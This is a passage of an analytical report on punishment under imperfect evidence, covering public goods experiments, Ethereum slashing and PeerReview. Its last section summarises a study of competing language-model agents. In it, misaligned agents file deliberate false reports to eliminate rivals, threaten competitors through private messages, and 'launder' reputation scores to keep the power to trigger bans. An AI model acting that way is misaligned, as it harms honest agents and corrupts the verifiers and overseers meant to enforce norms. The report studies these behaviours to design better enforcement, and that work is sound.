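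These losses did not fade over the course of the experiments, as they might have if a credible threat had eventually made punishment unnecessary. With accurate signals, Grechenig and colleagues' groups raised their share of the possible gain from 42% in the first five rounds to 69% in the last five. With 10% errors, the share fell from 48% to 44%. In Ambrus and Greiner's games with accurate records, groups that began and ended with full contributions never punished. With errors and regular punishment, no group began and ended with full contributions, and players kept punishing through all 50 rounds.

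### When an authority makes the mistakes

In these games, players chose whom to punish, but in *Judicial Error and Cooperation* (Markussen, Putterman and Tyran, 2014), a computer imposed the fines. The players were 390 economics students in Copenhagen, who played in groups of five and received 0.3 tokens for each token in the pool. The fine was 60% or 80% of whatever a player kept. The students played first without fines, then with accurate fines, and then with errors in either 25% or 50% of cases. Depending on the condition, an error either imposed the full fine on a player regardless of what they had contributed (a false positive for a contributor) or let a player off regardless (a false negative for a free rider).

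A player who contributes a token gets 0.3 back from the pool and, with the 80% fine, avoids losing 0.8. Contributing is therefore profitable, since the total of 1.1 is more than the token is worth. Errors reduce the expected saving from avoiding the fine. At an error rate of 12.5%, the saving falls to 0.7 and contributing is no longer profitable. Both error rates in the experiment were higher, and with the 60% fine contributing was not profitable even without errors.

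Selfish players would therefore contribute everything under an accurate 80% fine and nothing in any other condition. The students reacted less abruptly. The accurate 80% fine raised contributions from 24% to 86% of what they had, and the 60% fine roughly doubled them. Errors then reduced contributions by 23% to 42%, depending on the fine and the type of error, with larger reductions at the higher error rate. No comparison group repeated the accurate version, so some of the reduction may have come from playing another round.

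False positives and false negatives reduced contributions by about the same amount, as the deterrence condition predicts. The difference was significant in only one of the four combinations of fine and error rate, where false positives reduced contributions more. In an experiment where players could steal from one another, Rizzolli and Stanca found that punishing the innocent weakened deterrence slightly more than failing to punish the guilty, and attributed this to dislike of risk.

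The students still preferred missed free riders to wrongful fines, and would pay for that preference. With the 80% fine and 25% errors, wrongful fines cost a contributor four tokens a round on average, and students offered 4.6 tokens to avoid that regime. At the higher error rate, they offered less than the difference between the regimes was worth. Wrongful fines were considered unfair or very unfair by 58% of students, and missed free riders by 45%, but the offers showed no sign that students would pay extra for fairness.

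Earnings were significantly lower with error-prone fines than in the first round without fines, in seven of the eight combinations of fine, error rate and error type. This was partly because the fines left the game. A real authority could return the money to the group, as Becker assumes when he argues that fines are cheap. That would reduce the group's loss but would not compensate the players it had wrongly fined.

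Other experiments have produced conflicting results on whether harsher punishment can make up for a lower chance of being punished. Baumann and Friehe, in *Proof beyond a reasonable doubt*, studied a game in which players could take money from others and a third party decided whether to punish. Potential takers responded strongly to the probability of punishment but not to its size. Markussen and colleagues cite an experiment by DeAngelo and Charness in which severe but rare fines for simulated speeding deterred people more than milder, frequent fines with the same expected cost.

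The third parties in Baumann and Friehe's game also considered the quality of the evidence when deciding whether to punish. They had lost nothing themselves, unlike the players in Bonn, who punished more as their information got worse. This may be a reason to let an outsider decide, but the two games differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Punishing those who contribute more

Some players punish people who contributed at least as much as they did, which economists call antisocial punishment. It occurs even when everybody knows exactly who contributed, so better evidence alone does not prevent it.

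Ambrus and Greiner found that contributors were punished even in the first round, when no one had an earlier offence to avenge. With accurate records and strong punishment, the average contributor lost 4.6 tokens in that round. With regular punishment the loss was about 0.3, though the difference was not statistically significant. In *The Effect of Rewards and Sanctions in Provision of Public Goods*, Sefton, Shupp and Walker (2007) report that some players sanctioned group members who had contributed well above the average, and mention "blind revenge" as a possible motive. A player who has just lost money to an anonymous punisher may suspect the most generous contributors, who do most of the sanctioning.

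Antisocial punishment is more common in some populations than in others. Grechenig and colleagues cite a comparison across societies by Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, who found that antisocial punishment largely determines whether punishment produces cooperation. It was rare in Bonn, where Grechenig and colleagues ran their experiment, so the same error rates might do more damage elsewhere.

False signals also make malice hard to distinguish from error. If a tenth of the signals are wrong, someone who punishes a generous player can claim to have seen a low contribution, and nobody can disprove it. They would have no such excuse if all contributions were visible. Groups of agents that give a competitor bad ratings could use the same defence.

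One remedy is to require agreement before anyone can punish. In *Individual, Dictator, and Democratic punishment in public good games*, Ambrus and Greiner (2019) let groups decide by majority vote whether to punish a member. This led to more cooperation and higher earnings than individual punishment, whether or not the records contained errors. Voting worked mainly by curbing antisocial punishment, since a spiteful player needed others' support. It does not help if the record misleads everyone.

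Another remedy is to hand punishment over to a central authority. In *Information-sensitive Leviathans*, Nicklisch, Grechenig and Thöni (2016) let players move between groups with and without such an authority. Its popularity depended on how well players could observe each other's contributions and on whether it refrained from punishing cooperators.

### Rewards instead of punishments

Sefton and colleagues also compared sanctions with rewards. Groups of four first played ten ordinary rounds, in which each player had six tokens worth 10 cents each. For the next ten rounds, players received six more tokens that they could keep or use on one another. Some groups could use them only to sanction, some only to reward, and some to do either. A sanction cost the player who imposed it one 10-cent token and took 10 cents from the target, so the group lost 20 cents. A reward moved 10 cents from one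 player to another and cost the group nothing.

Players who could only reward spent 41% of their extra tokens on rewards in the first of these rounds and 3% in the last. Their contributions rose above those of groups with neither option, but fell sharply from the seventh round and ended slightly below them. Players who could only sanction reduced their spending less, from 31% to 16% of the tokens, and their contributions stayed above half of what they had. These groups earned the least, because their sanctions destroyed more than the extra contributions produced. Groups that could both reward and sanction contributed and earned the most.

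A one-token reward raised a player's contribution in the next round by about one token, compared with a tenth of a token for a one-token sanction. But players gave about the same rewards to people who contributed a little more than average as to those who contributed far more, so there was little reason to contribute far more than average.

People keep giving rewards for longer if the rewards are worth more to the recipient than they cost the giver. Rand, Dreber and colleagues compared such rewards with punishments over 50 rounds in *Positive Interactions Promote Public Cooperation* (2009). Rewards kept contributions as high as punishments did, and players earned more. Any two players could profit by rewarding each other, so rewards did not depend on generosity alone. In a much larger experiment, Alsobay and colleagues found that punishment consistently worked better when players could also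 give rewards.

Players in these comparisons saw accurate information about contributions. If some of that information were false, rewards would also lose some of their effect, because some would go to free riders and some contributors would get nothing. But a mistaken reward would do less direct harm than a mistaken sanction. In Sefton and colleagues' game, a mistaken reward gives 10 cents to the wrong person, while a mistaken sanction destroys 20 cents and may make a contributor give less in the next round.

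### How good the evidence has to be

Cooperation did not collapse as soon as players had reason to doubt what they saw, which it should have done if incentives needed indisputable evidence. In Bonn, contributions hardly changed when a tenth of the signals were wrong, and even when half were wrong, contributions were no lower than without punishment. In Copenhagen, contributions fell gradually, even where a theory that assumes selfish players predicts either a collapse or no change.

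Earnings were much more sensitive to error. With Grechenig and colleagues' rules, punishment stopped being worthwhile at an error rate of about 10%. With Ambrus and Greiner's regular punishment, linear interpolation between their two results puts that point at about 2%, while with strong punishment it lies above 10%. These are rough estimates from very few error rates, but they suggest that no single standard of evidence is right for every system. How much error a group can tolerate depends on what punishment costs, how much cooperation it adds and whether the errors fall mainly on contributors.

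The experiments therefore better support the weaker claim that imperfect evidence can sustain cooperation, though the people who cooperate may be better off without the system that enforces it. In Bonn, at 10% errors, contributions were nearly twice as high with punishment as without it, but players earned no more. An organiser who measured only compliance would have judged the punishment a success.

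Grechenig and colleagues recommend a high standard of proof, even if a group with poor information then cannot punish at all. They also argue against reducing a sanction to reflect doubt, which their players did to a small extent. In their view, the evidence is either good enough for the full sanction or too weak for any. PeerReview's treatment of suspects is a partial exception, because an honest computer, unlike the players in these experiments, can clear itself and end the consequences by answering a message.

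### From student players to other agents

If one token spent on punishment destroys three others, the group loses four tokens, whether the players are students or programs.

Punishing on a doubtful signal may be specific to people. Fehr and Gaechter traced punishment to anger, and an engineer could program a vehicle to ignore any signal below a chosen standard of reliability. Other software may be less predictable. Researchers have also had language models play public goods games, which tests more directly how such agents behave.

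Players in the experiments also lacked much of the evidence that agents in a lasting ecosystem would have. They were anonymous, and the experimenters reshuffled their labels or the order of their decisions every round, so nobody could notice if one player looked like a free rider far more often than chance would explain. With persistent identities, a group could wait for such a pattern before punishing anyone. In this respect, the experiments may exaggerate the damage from a given error rate.

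In another respect, these experiments may understate the problem. A computer produced the errors at random, and everyone was told how frequent they were. No player could forge a signal, frame a rival or hide a violation. Agents with money at stake might try all of these, and the organiser would not know the true error rate.

Even predictions from one public goods game to another are difficult. Alsobay and colleagues asked 53 academics, six of whom had published research on public goods games, to forecast the results of new games with punishment, given the rules and the results without it. The academics' average forecast was barely better than predicting the same average result for every game, and no more accurate than that of 500 members of the public.

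## Ethereum validators and penalties that require cryptographic proof

Grechenig and colleagues would let a group punish only when the evidence is good enough for the full sanction. Ethereum applies a similar rule to real money. It is a blockchain, a ledger of transactions that thousands of computers maintain without a central operator. Anyone can take part by depositing a stake of at least 32 ether, Ethereum's currency, and running a validator, a program that votes on the order of transactions. Validators earn ether for timely votes. If somebody proves cryptographically that a validator broke certain rules, it automatically loses part or all of its stake, a penalty called slashing.

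Ethereum divides time into slots of 12 seconds and groups 32 slots into an epoch. In each slot, a randomly selected validator proposes a block of transactions. Blocks at the start of an epoch serve as checkpoints. Every validator votes once per epoch, naming the block it considers the latest (the head) and two checkpoints, a source that validators have already approved and a newer target. A checkpoint becomes final once validators with two thirds of the total stake have approved it and then the next one. People can then rely on the transactions up to that checkpoint.

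The guide *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties* lists what each part of a vote earns as a share of the validator's base reward for each epoch. A timely vote earns 14/64 of the base reward for the correct source, 26/64 for the correct target and 14/64 for the correct head. The rest is for proposing blocks and serving on a rotating committee. The base reward is 64B/√T, where B is the validator's stake and T is the total stake, both in billionths of an ether. If the total stake is 36 million ether, a validator with 32 ether that votes perfectly for a year earns about 0.75 ether from its votes.

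### Contradictory signatures as proof

A digital signature is a number that a computer calculates from a message and a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that whoever signed that exact message had the secret key.

Validators sign every block they propose and every vote they cast. If a validator signs two messages when the rules allow it to sign only one of them, the signed messages are enough to prove the violation. It doesn't matter who presents them or why, because even a hostile rival can't forge the signatures without the validator's secret key. A report about a vehicle, by contrast, is only as reliable as the reporting car's sensors and its owner's honesty.

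A validator may propose only one block for a slot. Suppose the validator chosen for slot 500 signs one block in which Alice pays her last ether to Bob and another in which she pays it to Carol. Each block is valid on its own, but the two signatures together prove that the validator broke this rule.

The other slashable offences concern votes. *Part 3* of Benjamin Edgington's eth2book handbook gives the exact tests. A double vote consists of two different votes with the same target epoch. For example, a validator might vote for two different blocks as the checkpoint of epoch 20. Two votes with the same checkpoints but different head blocks also count.

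A vote with source s₁ and target t₁ surrounds a vote with source s₂ and target t₂ if s₁ < s₂ and t₂ < t₁. A validator that has voted to go from checkpoint 11 to checkpoint 12 is not allowed to vote to go from 10 to 15, because the second vote would surround the first. The second vote skips checkpoints 11 and 12, so it could help approve a conflicting history even though the two votes have different target epochs.

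These rules cover the most serious attack on the ledger, in which two conflicting histories both become final. Each history needs votes from two thirds of the stake, so the two sets of voters must overlap by at least one third of the stake. The validators in the overlap voted for both histories, and their signatures prove it. *Commitment Attacks on Ethereum's Reward Mechanism* (2024) calls this property accountable safety. If safety fails, cryptographic proof identifies at least a set number of violators, and the probability that it identifies an honest validator is negligible. The q in the deterrence condition is therefore close to zero, as long as honest validators keep their keys secret and run correct software.

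The disadvantage is that the norm has to be narrow. Nobody can have a validator slashed for voting for the wrong head or leaving a rival's transaction out of its block, because it has not contradicted itself by doing either.

### How PeerReview caught contradictions

Haeberlen and colleagues used contradictory signatures as evidence in 2007. According to eth2book's *Part 2*, the idea of slashing goes back to Slasher, an algorithm that Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin proposed in 2014.

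The storage server that promises eight units to one client and five to another could try to hide this by keeping a separate log for each client. To prevent this, PeerReview attaches a signed fingerprint of the sender's log to every message and every receipt. The fingerprint of entry k is

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁, sₖ, tₖ, H(cₖ)),

where H is the function that calculates fingerprints, sₖ is the entry's number, tₖ its type and cₖ its content. A computer that signs the latest fingerprint therefore commits itself to its whole log up to that entry.

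PeerReview also assigns each computer a group of other computers as witnesses. Everyone who has dealt with the computer sends the witnesses the fingerprints it signed. The witnesses regularly request all log entries between the oldest and newest fingerprints and check that the other fingerprints match those entries. An honest computer can always supply the entries because it has only one log. The server with two logs cannot, because no single log matches the fingerprints it signed for both clients. If it supplies either log, the witnesses can use its signatures to prove that it cheated. If it supplies neither, it remains under suspicion.

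Haeberlen and colleagues proved that if a computer breaks the protocol in a way that affects an honest one, every honest computer will eventually expose or permanently suspect a faulty computer involved. They also proved that an honest computer is never exposed and never suspected forever, because it can answer any accusation from its log.

The first guarantee requires at least one honest witness for every faulty computer. If up to 10% of 1,000 computers may be faulty, each computer needs 100 witnesses to make this certain. If the organisers accept a 0.1% chance that some faulty computer has only faulty witnesses, six per computer are enough. With 10,000 computers, certainty requires 1,000 witnesses per computer, while accepting the 0.1% chance reduces this to seven.

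Relying on witnesses invites second-order free-riding, so Diarra, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues (2014), in *FullReview*, designed a successor for networks with selfish members.

Ethereum's slashing rules cover far fewer acts than PeerReview does, but two short messages are enough to prove each act, without logs or replays.

### What an offence costs

Once a block includes the proof, the offender loses an initial penalty and has to leave. An extra penalty follows about 18 days later, and the remaining stake stays locked for about 36 days in total. Let B be the offender's stake, T the total stake of all validators, and X the stake of all validators slashed within 18 days before or after the offender. Then

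initial penalty = B/4096,

extra penalty = B × min(1, 3X/T),

payment to the validator whose block includes the proof = B/4096.

These are the rules in *Electra*, which specifies the part of Ethereum's 2025 Pectra upgrade that concerns validators. As Edgington explains in eth2book, a slashed validator also counts as absent until its stake is released, so it is penalized every epoch for missing the source and target votes.

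The table shows what a validator with 32 ether loses if the total stake stays at 36 million.

| Stake slashed in the same period | Initial penalty | Extra penalty | Penalties for absence | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 ether (one offender) | 0.008 | 0.0001 | 0.055 | 0.06 |
| 1% of all stake | 0.008 | 0.96 | about 0.05 | 1.0 |
| 10% of all stake | 0.008 | 9.6 | about 0.05 | 9.7 |
| One third of all stake | 0.008 | everything left | none left to take | 32 |

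A validator that offends alone loses about 0.2% of its stake, mostly in penalties for absence. If validators holding a third of all stake offend together, the multiplier of three raises the extra penalty to 100% of each offender's stake. A third is also the smallest share that can make two conflicting histories final.

The penalty depends on the danger to the ledger, and a single validator can hardly endanger the ledger by voting twice. But a lone offender may have other ways to profit. By the deterrence condition, a sanction of 0.06 ether alone cannot deter an offence that earns more than that, even if detection is certain. The offender also loses roughly another 0.07 ether in rewards missed over about five weeks. After that, the validator's owner can deposit the remaining stake again under a new key.

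Before Pectra, the initial penalty was 1/32 of the stake, or one ether for a validator with 32. Pectra raised the maximum stake that counts for one validator from 32 to 2,048 ether so that large operators could merge their validators. At the old rate, a merged validator of the maximum size would have lost 64 ether for a single mistake, which would have discouraged mergers. In a draft, mikeneuder argued that penalties should remain a credible threat against serious attacks without discouraging useful changes such as these mergers.

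*Slashing penalty analysis; EIP-7251* (mike and barnabé, 2023) proposed an initial penalty that was either fixed or grew more slowly than the stake, and an extra penalty that rose with the square of the share of total stake slashed. Pectra's developers kept both penalties proportional but reduced the initial one to 1/4096 of the validator's stake, so a validator with 2,048 ether now initially loses half an ether.

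They also changed how the code rounds the extra penalty. It used to round down to a whole ether, so in the example above, a validator with 32 ether would have paid nothing extra unless Ethereum slashed more than 11,700 such validators, with a combined stake of at least 375,000 ether, in the same period. Now even a single offender pays a tiny amount.

The next upgrade, Glamsterdam, was still in testing in late November 2026 and had no date for the main network, according to EconoTimes' *Ethereum’s Glamsterdam Upgrade Set for Dec. 15 Hoodi Testnet Activation* (2026). Glamsterdam's draft specification, Ethereum's *Gloas*, stops slashed validators from being selected to propose blocks but lists no new penalty rates.

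### Getting the proof into a block

*Too Late to Slash* (2026) studies how validators might coordinate contradictory votes without risking their stakes. It divides slashing into generating evidence, verifying it and applying the penalty. Ethereum's rules make verification easy, but somebody still has to find the two contradictory messages and include them in a block.

For an offender with 32 ether staked, the proposer who includes the proof receives about 0.008 ether, the same amount as the initial penalty. The first step of slashing therefore now only moves money from the offender to the proposer. Before Pectra, the proposer received 1/512 of the stake, which was a sixteenth of the initial penalty, and the protocol destroyed the rest of that penalty. An owner who reported their own validator in a block they proposed would now get the whole initial penalty back but would still pay the other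 penalties.

The code can also split the reward, giving seven eighths to whoever discovers the evidence and one eighth to the block's proposer. Ethereum does not use this option because a proposer could copy the evidence and claim the discovery. People who search for offences therefore earn nothing unless they also propose the block. Edgington reports that enough people run detectors voluntarily, and the whole network needs only one that works.

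Detection has been fast. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* (2023) examined every slashing up to 15 May 2023 and found that 81% happened within ten slots (two minutes) of the offence. Speed matters because a validator that leaves can be slashed only until about 27 hours after it stops voting.

*STAKESURE* (2024) compares the payoffs and finds that slashing makes it much more expensive to bribe validators who hold a third of the stake, because a bribed validator loses its stake if the attack fails. If the attack succeeds, the validator may keep its stake, because the penalty takes effect only in a history that includes the proof, and successful attackers may be able to decide which history survives. In that case, the honest validators would have to agree outside the protocol to reject the attackers' version.

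### Why a missing vote costs less

A missing vote does not prove that the validator did anything wrong. Its computer may have crashed, or its message may have arrived late. A vote counts only once a block includes it, so proposers may also have censored it by leaving it out. For much the same reason, PeerReview can only suspect a silent computer.

Ethereum therefore uses milder rules for absence. A validator that misses the source or target vote loses as much as it would have earned for that vote. A validator that misses the head vote or fails to propose a block forgoes the reward but is not penalized. *Security Review of Ethereum Beacon Clients* (2021) distinguishes these penalties from slashing because being offline or miscasting a vote is unlikely to be malicious.

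In the example with 36 million ether at stake, a validator with 32 ether loses about 0.0015 ether for a day offline. Honest validators also lose ether when their connections fail, so q is well above zero, but the penalty is small and stops when the validator returns. Unlike a PeerReview suspect that answers, the validator does not get back what it lost.

Penalties for absence increase when validators with more than a third of the stake are missing, because the others cannot reach the two-thirds majority needed to finalise blocks. After four epochs without a final checkpoint, an emergency rule called the inactivity leak starts reducing the absent validators' stakes. It continues until they hold less than a third of the total, so that the remaining validators can finalise blocks again. This happened on Medalla, a test network.

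The leak does not distinguish between validators that stay away to stop the network and validators that have lost their connection. It needs no proof of guilt because its purpose is to get the ledger working again.

### Slashings so far

Rated Network's *Slashings*, a running count whose latest dated entry is from March 2026, lists 573 slashed validators in 151 events. The largest event involved 77 validators. The slashed validators lost about 0.001% of all staked ether. *Ethereum Proof-of-Stake Consensus Layer* reports 248 slashings by May 2023, 230 for votes and 18 for block proposals.

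Most slashed validators belonged to large companies or individuals. Operators with more than 5,000 validators had 243 slashed, and people running their own had 227. The exchange Kraken had the most slashed, with 108, followed by Bitcoin Suisse with 99 and the infrastructure company Ankr with 50. Kraken also included 38 proofs against others in its blocks, second to Coinbase's 57. Large operators propose many blocks, so they often have the chance to include a proof.

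Nearly all of these cases seem to have been mistakes. As far as Edgington could determine, every slashing but one happened because an operator ran the same validator keys on two computers at once, perhaps to keep voting if one failed, and the two computers signed contradictory votes. The exception was a proposer that attacked a relay, a service that passes ready-made blocks to proposers.

The low count could mean that slashing deters attacks, that few validators want to attack, or that detectors miss offences. An academic paper claimed that many offences had gone unpunished. The note *Contract Enforcement and Decentralized Consensus* checks one of the paper's examples, in which validator 5942 supposedly cast conflicting votes that appeared in two blocks. The check used records from the note writer's own computer and, like other attempts before it, could not confirm the example.

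Anyone can use public records to make such a check, but only for votes that reached a block or that somebody kept. If a validator sends a contradictory vote only to its accomplices, honest validators may never see it, and PeerReview has the same limitation.

### The 40 validators slashed in September 2025

On 10 September 2025, Ethereum slashed 40 validators in two incidents. All used SSV Network software, which divides the running of a validator among several operators. SSV Network's *Post-Mortem* (2025) reports that the first incident affected one validator and the second, about an hour and a half later, affected 39. The 39 belonged to Ankr, which confirmed within hours that a maintenance mistake had started a second copy of the validators outside SSV's system.

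The single case remained unexplained. The public record contained two votes by the same validator for one epoch, but the logs of SSV's software contained only one signature. SSV Network concluded that the other signature came from elsewhere. This is plausible, but the logs may be incomplete, so the software may still have signed twice. There is no independent evidence here like the owner's admission in Ankr's case.

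EthStaker's notice for Ethereum users, *Mass Slashing Event 10 Sep 2025* (2025), also blames operator error and says SSV's software was not at fault. It refers readers to SSV Network's account for the details, so it adds little independent support.

The signatures immediately identified the 40 keys but not the companies behind them. According to CryptoSlate's *Ethereum slashing wipes funds of 40 validators punished for double-signing*, early reports pointed to StakeFi, Allnodes and SSV Network, but further investigation later connected most of the validators to Ankr. The word "wipes" in the headline exaggerates the losses. The article gives a figure for only one validator, which lost 0.3 ether, and an initial penalty of that size would imply a stake of about 1,200 ether.

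### A proven act without a proven intention

An operator who accidentally runs two copies of a validator produces the same evidence as an attacker. By this report's definitions, penalizing that operator is not a false positive, because the norm forbids contradictory signatures whatever the reason. It is a false positive when the owner of a stolen key loses their stake, because they did not sign the contradictory messages.

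A thief who can sign for a victim's validators can threaten to have them slashed unless the victim pays a ransom. *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators* (2023) examines this attack. If the victim tries to withdraw the validators, the thief can have them slashed before they exit. Exiting takes more than a day even without a queue, and weeks or months if many others are leaving. Requiring evidence for slashing doesn't protect the victim, because the thief can produce valid signatures. Pectra has weakened the threat by greatly reducing the penalty for an isolated slashing.

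Ethereum's developers and users disagree about how severely to punish mistakes. Edgington argues for removing the initial penalty because it has only ever hurt small operators who misconfigured their computers, and he sees little reason for the long period of further penalties. Buterin defends that period as a way to stop validators from slashing themselves to escape an inactivity leak, but Edgington replies that they could leave in the normal way. Buterin also intended the penalty for double proposals to discourage operators from running a main and a backup computer at the same time, which implies that punishing an accident is justified if it makes operators more careful.

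The extra penalty is the closest thing in the rules to a test of intent, since an attack requires many validators to offend at about the same time. But a software bug can also make many validators offend at once. If validators with a third of the stake ran the same program, and a bug made it sign contradictory votes, their owners would lose their entire stake without having planned an attack. Operators can reduce this risk by choosing software that few others use.

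## AI agents that report their competitors

Ethereum slashes a validator only on cryptographic proof, but violations of most norms for AI agents can't be proved this way. Whether an advertisement is deceptive is a matter of judgement, so a rival can report it as deceptive and hope the verifier agrees. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) studied competing language-model agents that can report one another, where a report can lead to an agent's removal from the system.

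### Three ways to compete

Ye and Steinhardt built three simulated environments and ran each for up to 15 rounds. In a typical round, an agent must act, and it may also send private messages and report any number of other agents, once each. A report names a target and gives a reason in the agent's own words. The instructions state that reporting is every agent's responsibility and that a report may get its target banned. Agents see a list of banned agents but not who reported them, so they have little opportunity to retaliate.

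In the social media environment, each agent advertises a product. A language model plays 64 users, who each vote for a favourite post or abstain, and an agent scores one point per vote. If 16 agents share the votes equally, each gets four, and banning one raises the others' share to about 4.3. The norms come from Meta's advertising standards and forbid, among other things, deceptive claims and body shaming.

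In the chatbot environment, agents meet in random pairs and answer the same request. Five simulated users vote for the better answer, and a leaderboard shows which agents have won most. The norms, which come from OpenAI's policies, forbid helping with crimes but also require answers to be helpful and accurate, which is much harder to judge. In early trials the agents hardly thought about reporting, so Ye and Steinhardt added a reminder to consider how to improve their standing on the leaderboard and whether their last opponent had broken a norm. Every agent, good or bad, got the reminder, but it may still have encouraged some of them to connect reporting an opponent with improving their own standing.

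In the fishery, up to 20 agents share a lake that starts with 3,000 fish. Each may take up to 100 a round, and its catch is its score. If P fish remain after a round, the population grows by 0.3P(1 − P/3000) before the next. Growth peaks at 225 fish, when 1,500 remain, so 16 agents could take 14 each per round indefinitely. If all 16 took 100, they would empty the lake in the second round and end the fishery. The norms, based on a United Nations code of conduct for fisheries, call for sustainable catches and honesty about them. Each agent can see what the others caught.

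### How the bad agents were made

Half the agents in each run were good and half were bad. Ye and Steinhardt made some of the bad ones by finetuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. The data was bad advice and insecure computer code, and had nothing to do with reports. Earlier research had found that such narrow training can make a model misbehave much more widely, an effect called emergent misalignment. These agents represent systems that their developers damaged by accident.

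Other bad agents got their character from an aggressive prompt, which had three versions. The first told them to maximise their reward at all costs and forget ethical constraints, but did not mention reports. The second added a hint that the enforcement system could help eliminate competitors, and the third told them outright to use the report tool for this. Good agents in these runs received a friendly prompt that asked them to report any violations they saw.

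### False reports against rivals

The simplest enforcement rule, Naive, bans every agent that anyone reports. Under this rule, the finetuned bad agents filed a much larger share of false reports than good agents did on social media and in the chatbot contest. Good agents lost their places nearly as fast as bad ones. The p and q in the deterrence condition were almost equal, so the threat of a ban gave agents hardly any reason to follow the norms.

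In the fishery, the same kind of agent filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt attribute the difference to self-interest. An advertiser gains about as much from removing an honest rival as from removing a dishonest one. In the fishery, removing any agent leaves more fish, but removing one that takes 100 a round leaves far more than removing one that takes 14. The agents with the largest catches are also the most likely to be breaking the norms, so a selfish agent gains most by accusing agents that have broken them.

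Reports in the fishery could also be more accurate by chance, if more of the agents there were guilty. In a sample of transcripts, the study's AI judge found violations by 31% of agents on social media, 56% in the chatbot contest and 55% in the fishery. A random accusation would therefore be right more often in the fishery than on social media, but only about as often as in the chatbot contest, where the bad agents' reports were mostly false. Reporters in the fishery also have better evidence, because every catch is visible. But agents with the aggressive prompt filed false reports there far more often than the finetuned agents, who had the same evidence.

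The agents' written reasoning suggests that many false reports were deliberate. One finetuned agent planned to report a competitor with a similar product because "it's always good to eliminate competition". Ye and Steinhardt had an AI tool search 896 social media transcripts for passages that tied a report to a competitive advantage, and it found such passages far more often among bad agents than among good ones. The true rate may be higher, because an agent can act on a motive without writing it down. A few bad agents also used private messages to threaten competitors or ask others to report someone.

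Prompting agents to be aggressive raised the rate of false reports only modestly on social media and in the chatbot contest. The rate came close to that of the finetuned agents only when the prompted agents were also given a hint about reporting. In the fishery, aggressive agents reported so indiscriminately that most of the population was gone within three rounds. An agent's misuse of reports is not very surprising after a prompt has told it to abandon all ethics. The finetuned agents are more troubling because nobody had trained or told them to misuse reports.

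Ye and Steinhardt repeated the finetuning experiment with a different model, GPT-OSS-120B, and got the same pattern in all three environments. When they doubled the finetuning data from 10,000 to 20,000 examples, bad agents on social media filed more false reports, while good agents filed more accurate ones. The number of competitors made no clear difference. Either false reports benefit an agent however many rivals it has, or these models were not sophisticated enough to adapt to the intensity of the competition.

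### Checking reports and punishing false ones

Under the second mechanism, Checked, a small language model verifies each report. It takes as input the norms, the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's stated reason, then outputs 0, 0.5 or 1. Only a 1 leads to a ban. This stops many fabricated reports, but the platform has to run a check for every report, and a false reporter faces no penalty. If the verifier wrongly upheld one false report in ten, and its errors were independent, a rival that accused the same honest agent in 14 successive rounds would have a 77% chance of getting it banned.

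Backfire removes the reporter if the verifier rejects the report. This stops a bad agent from filing accusations until one succeeds. But honest agents also make mistakes. Even with a perfect verifier, an honest agent that files one report a round and is right 95% of the time would have only about an even chance of surviving 14 rounds. A verifier that misses real violations makes this worse, because an agent can then be removed for a true report.

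Backfire makes second-order free-riding more attractive because only the reporter risks its place. A careful agent might respond by reporting nothing, so the agents that stay silent may be the most scrupulous ones, who worry about being wrong.

A smaller penalty would reduce this problem. *Breaking the Secret* (2026) proposes a scheme for robots that may collude, in which a robot that informs on its accomplices has to put down a deposit. It gets the deposit back with a reward if the report is valid, and forfeits it if the report is invalid or malicious. Suppose a false accusation succeeds one time in ten and is then worth 90 to the accuser. Any deposit above 10 makes lying unprofitable on average. With a deposit of about 10, an honest reporter whose accusations succeed nine times in ten would lose an average of about 1 per report, which a modest reward would cover.

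### Weighting reports by the reporter's record

RepVote keeps the verifier but gives more weight to reporters that have been right before. Each agent has a reliability score,

ρ = (α + v)/(α + β + v + f),

where v is the number of its reports that the verifier upheld and f the number it rejected. The constants α and β set the starting score. Ye and Steinhardt use α = 2 and β = 1, so a newcomer starts at 2/3, as if it had already filed two valid reports and one false one.

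When an agent reports another, its score is added to the target's suspicion score. The verifier examines the target only once suspicion reaches 2/3, then resets suspicion to zero and updates the score of every agent that contributed. A newcomer's score is high enough to trigger a check alone. After one false report, its score falls to 2/4, so a check requires another agent to report the same target or the newcomer to report it again. A false reporter stays in the system but loses influence, a much milder penalty than Backfire imposes for an honest mistake.

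An agent can exploit RepVote by mixing true reports with false ones. In the long run its score approaches the share of its reports that are valid, so it can keep the power to trigger a check on its own as long as fewer than a third of them are false. It can report obvious violations to raise its score, then use that power to attack a rival with false reports. Ye and Steinhardt call this laundering.

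EscRepVote makes each further false report more expensive than the last:

ρ = (α + v)/(α + β + v + k(1 + 2 + … + f)).

With k = 3, the first false report counts as three, the second as six and the third as nine. The table shows the scores of an agent that has filed only false reports, and how many valid reports it would need to bring its score back to 2/3.

| False reports | RepVote score | Valid reports needed to recover | EscRepVote score | Valid reports needed to recover |
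|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 0.33 | 6 |
| 2 | 0.40 | 4 | 0.17 | 18 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 6 | 0.10 | 36 |

Tripling the penalty without escalating it would not be enough, because an agent could still keep its score above 2/3 indefinitely if fewer than one in seven of its reports were false. Out of 300 reports, an agent that never let its score drop below 2/3 could make up to 100 false ones under RepVote and 42 with a fixed triple penalty, but only nine under EscRepVote. That last limit grows roughly with the square root of the total number of reports, so even an agent with a long and mostly honest record can make very few false ones.

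Escalation has a drawback that Ye and Steinhardt do not dwell on. They prove that the score of any agent with a constant share of false reports eventually falls to zero, and this applies to honest agents too, because the formula does not distinguish mistakes from lies. An honest agent that errs in one report out of ten has a score of exactly 2/3 after 20 reports and drops below that for good with its next mistake. One that errs 2% of the time lasts for about 770 reports before this happens. This hardly matters in a simulation of 15 rounds, but on a permanent platform the most diligent reporters would gradually lose their influence. Letting old mistakes expire would help, much as Kusnirakova and Buhnova would let old trust scores decay towards neutral, but it would also let a patient attacker start again.

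Platforms with human users have used similar methods. AFP's *Facebook flags users who try to 'game' fact-checking effort* (2018) describes how Facebook scored users from zero to one on how reliably they reported false news. The score depended partly on how often users flagged as fake stories that fact-checkers had verified, and Facebook used it as one of many signals to decide which posts to send to fact-checkers first. Some people had been reporting stories simply because they disagreed with them.

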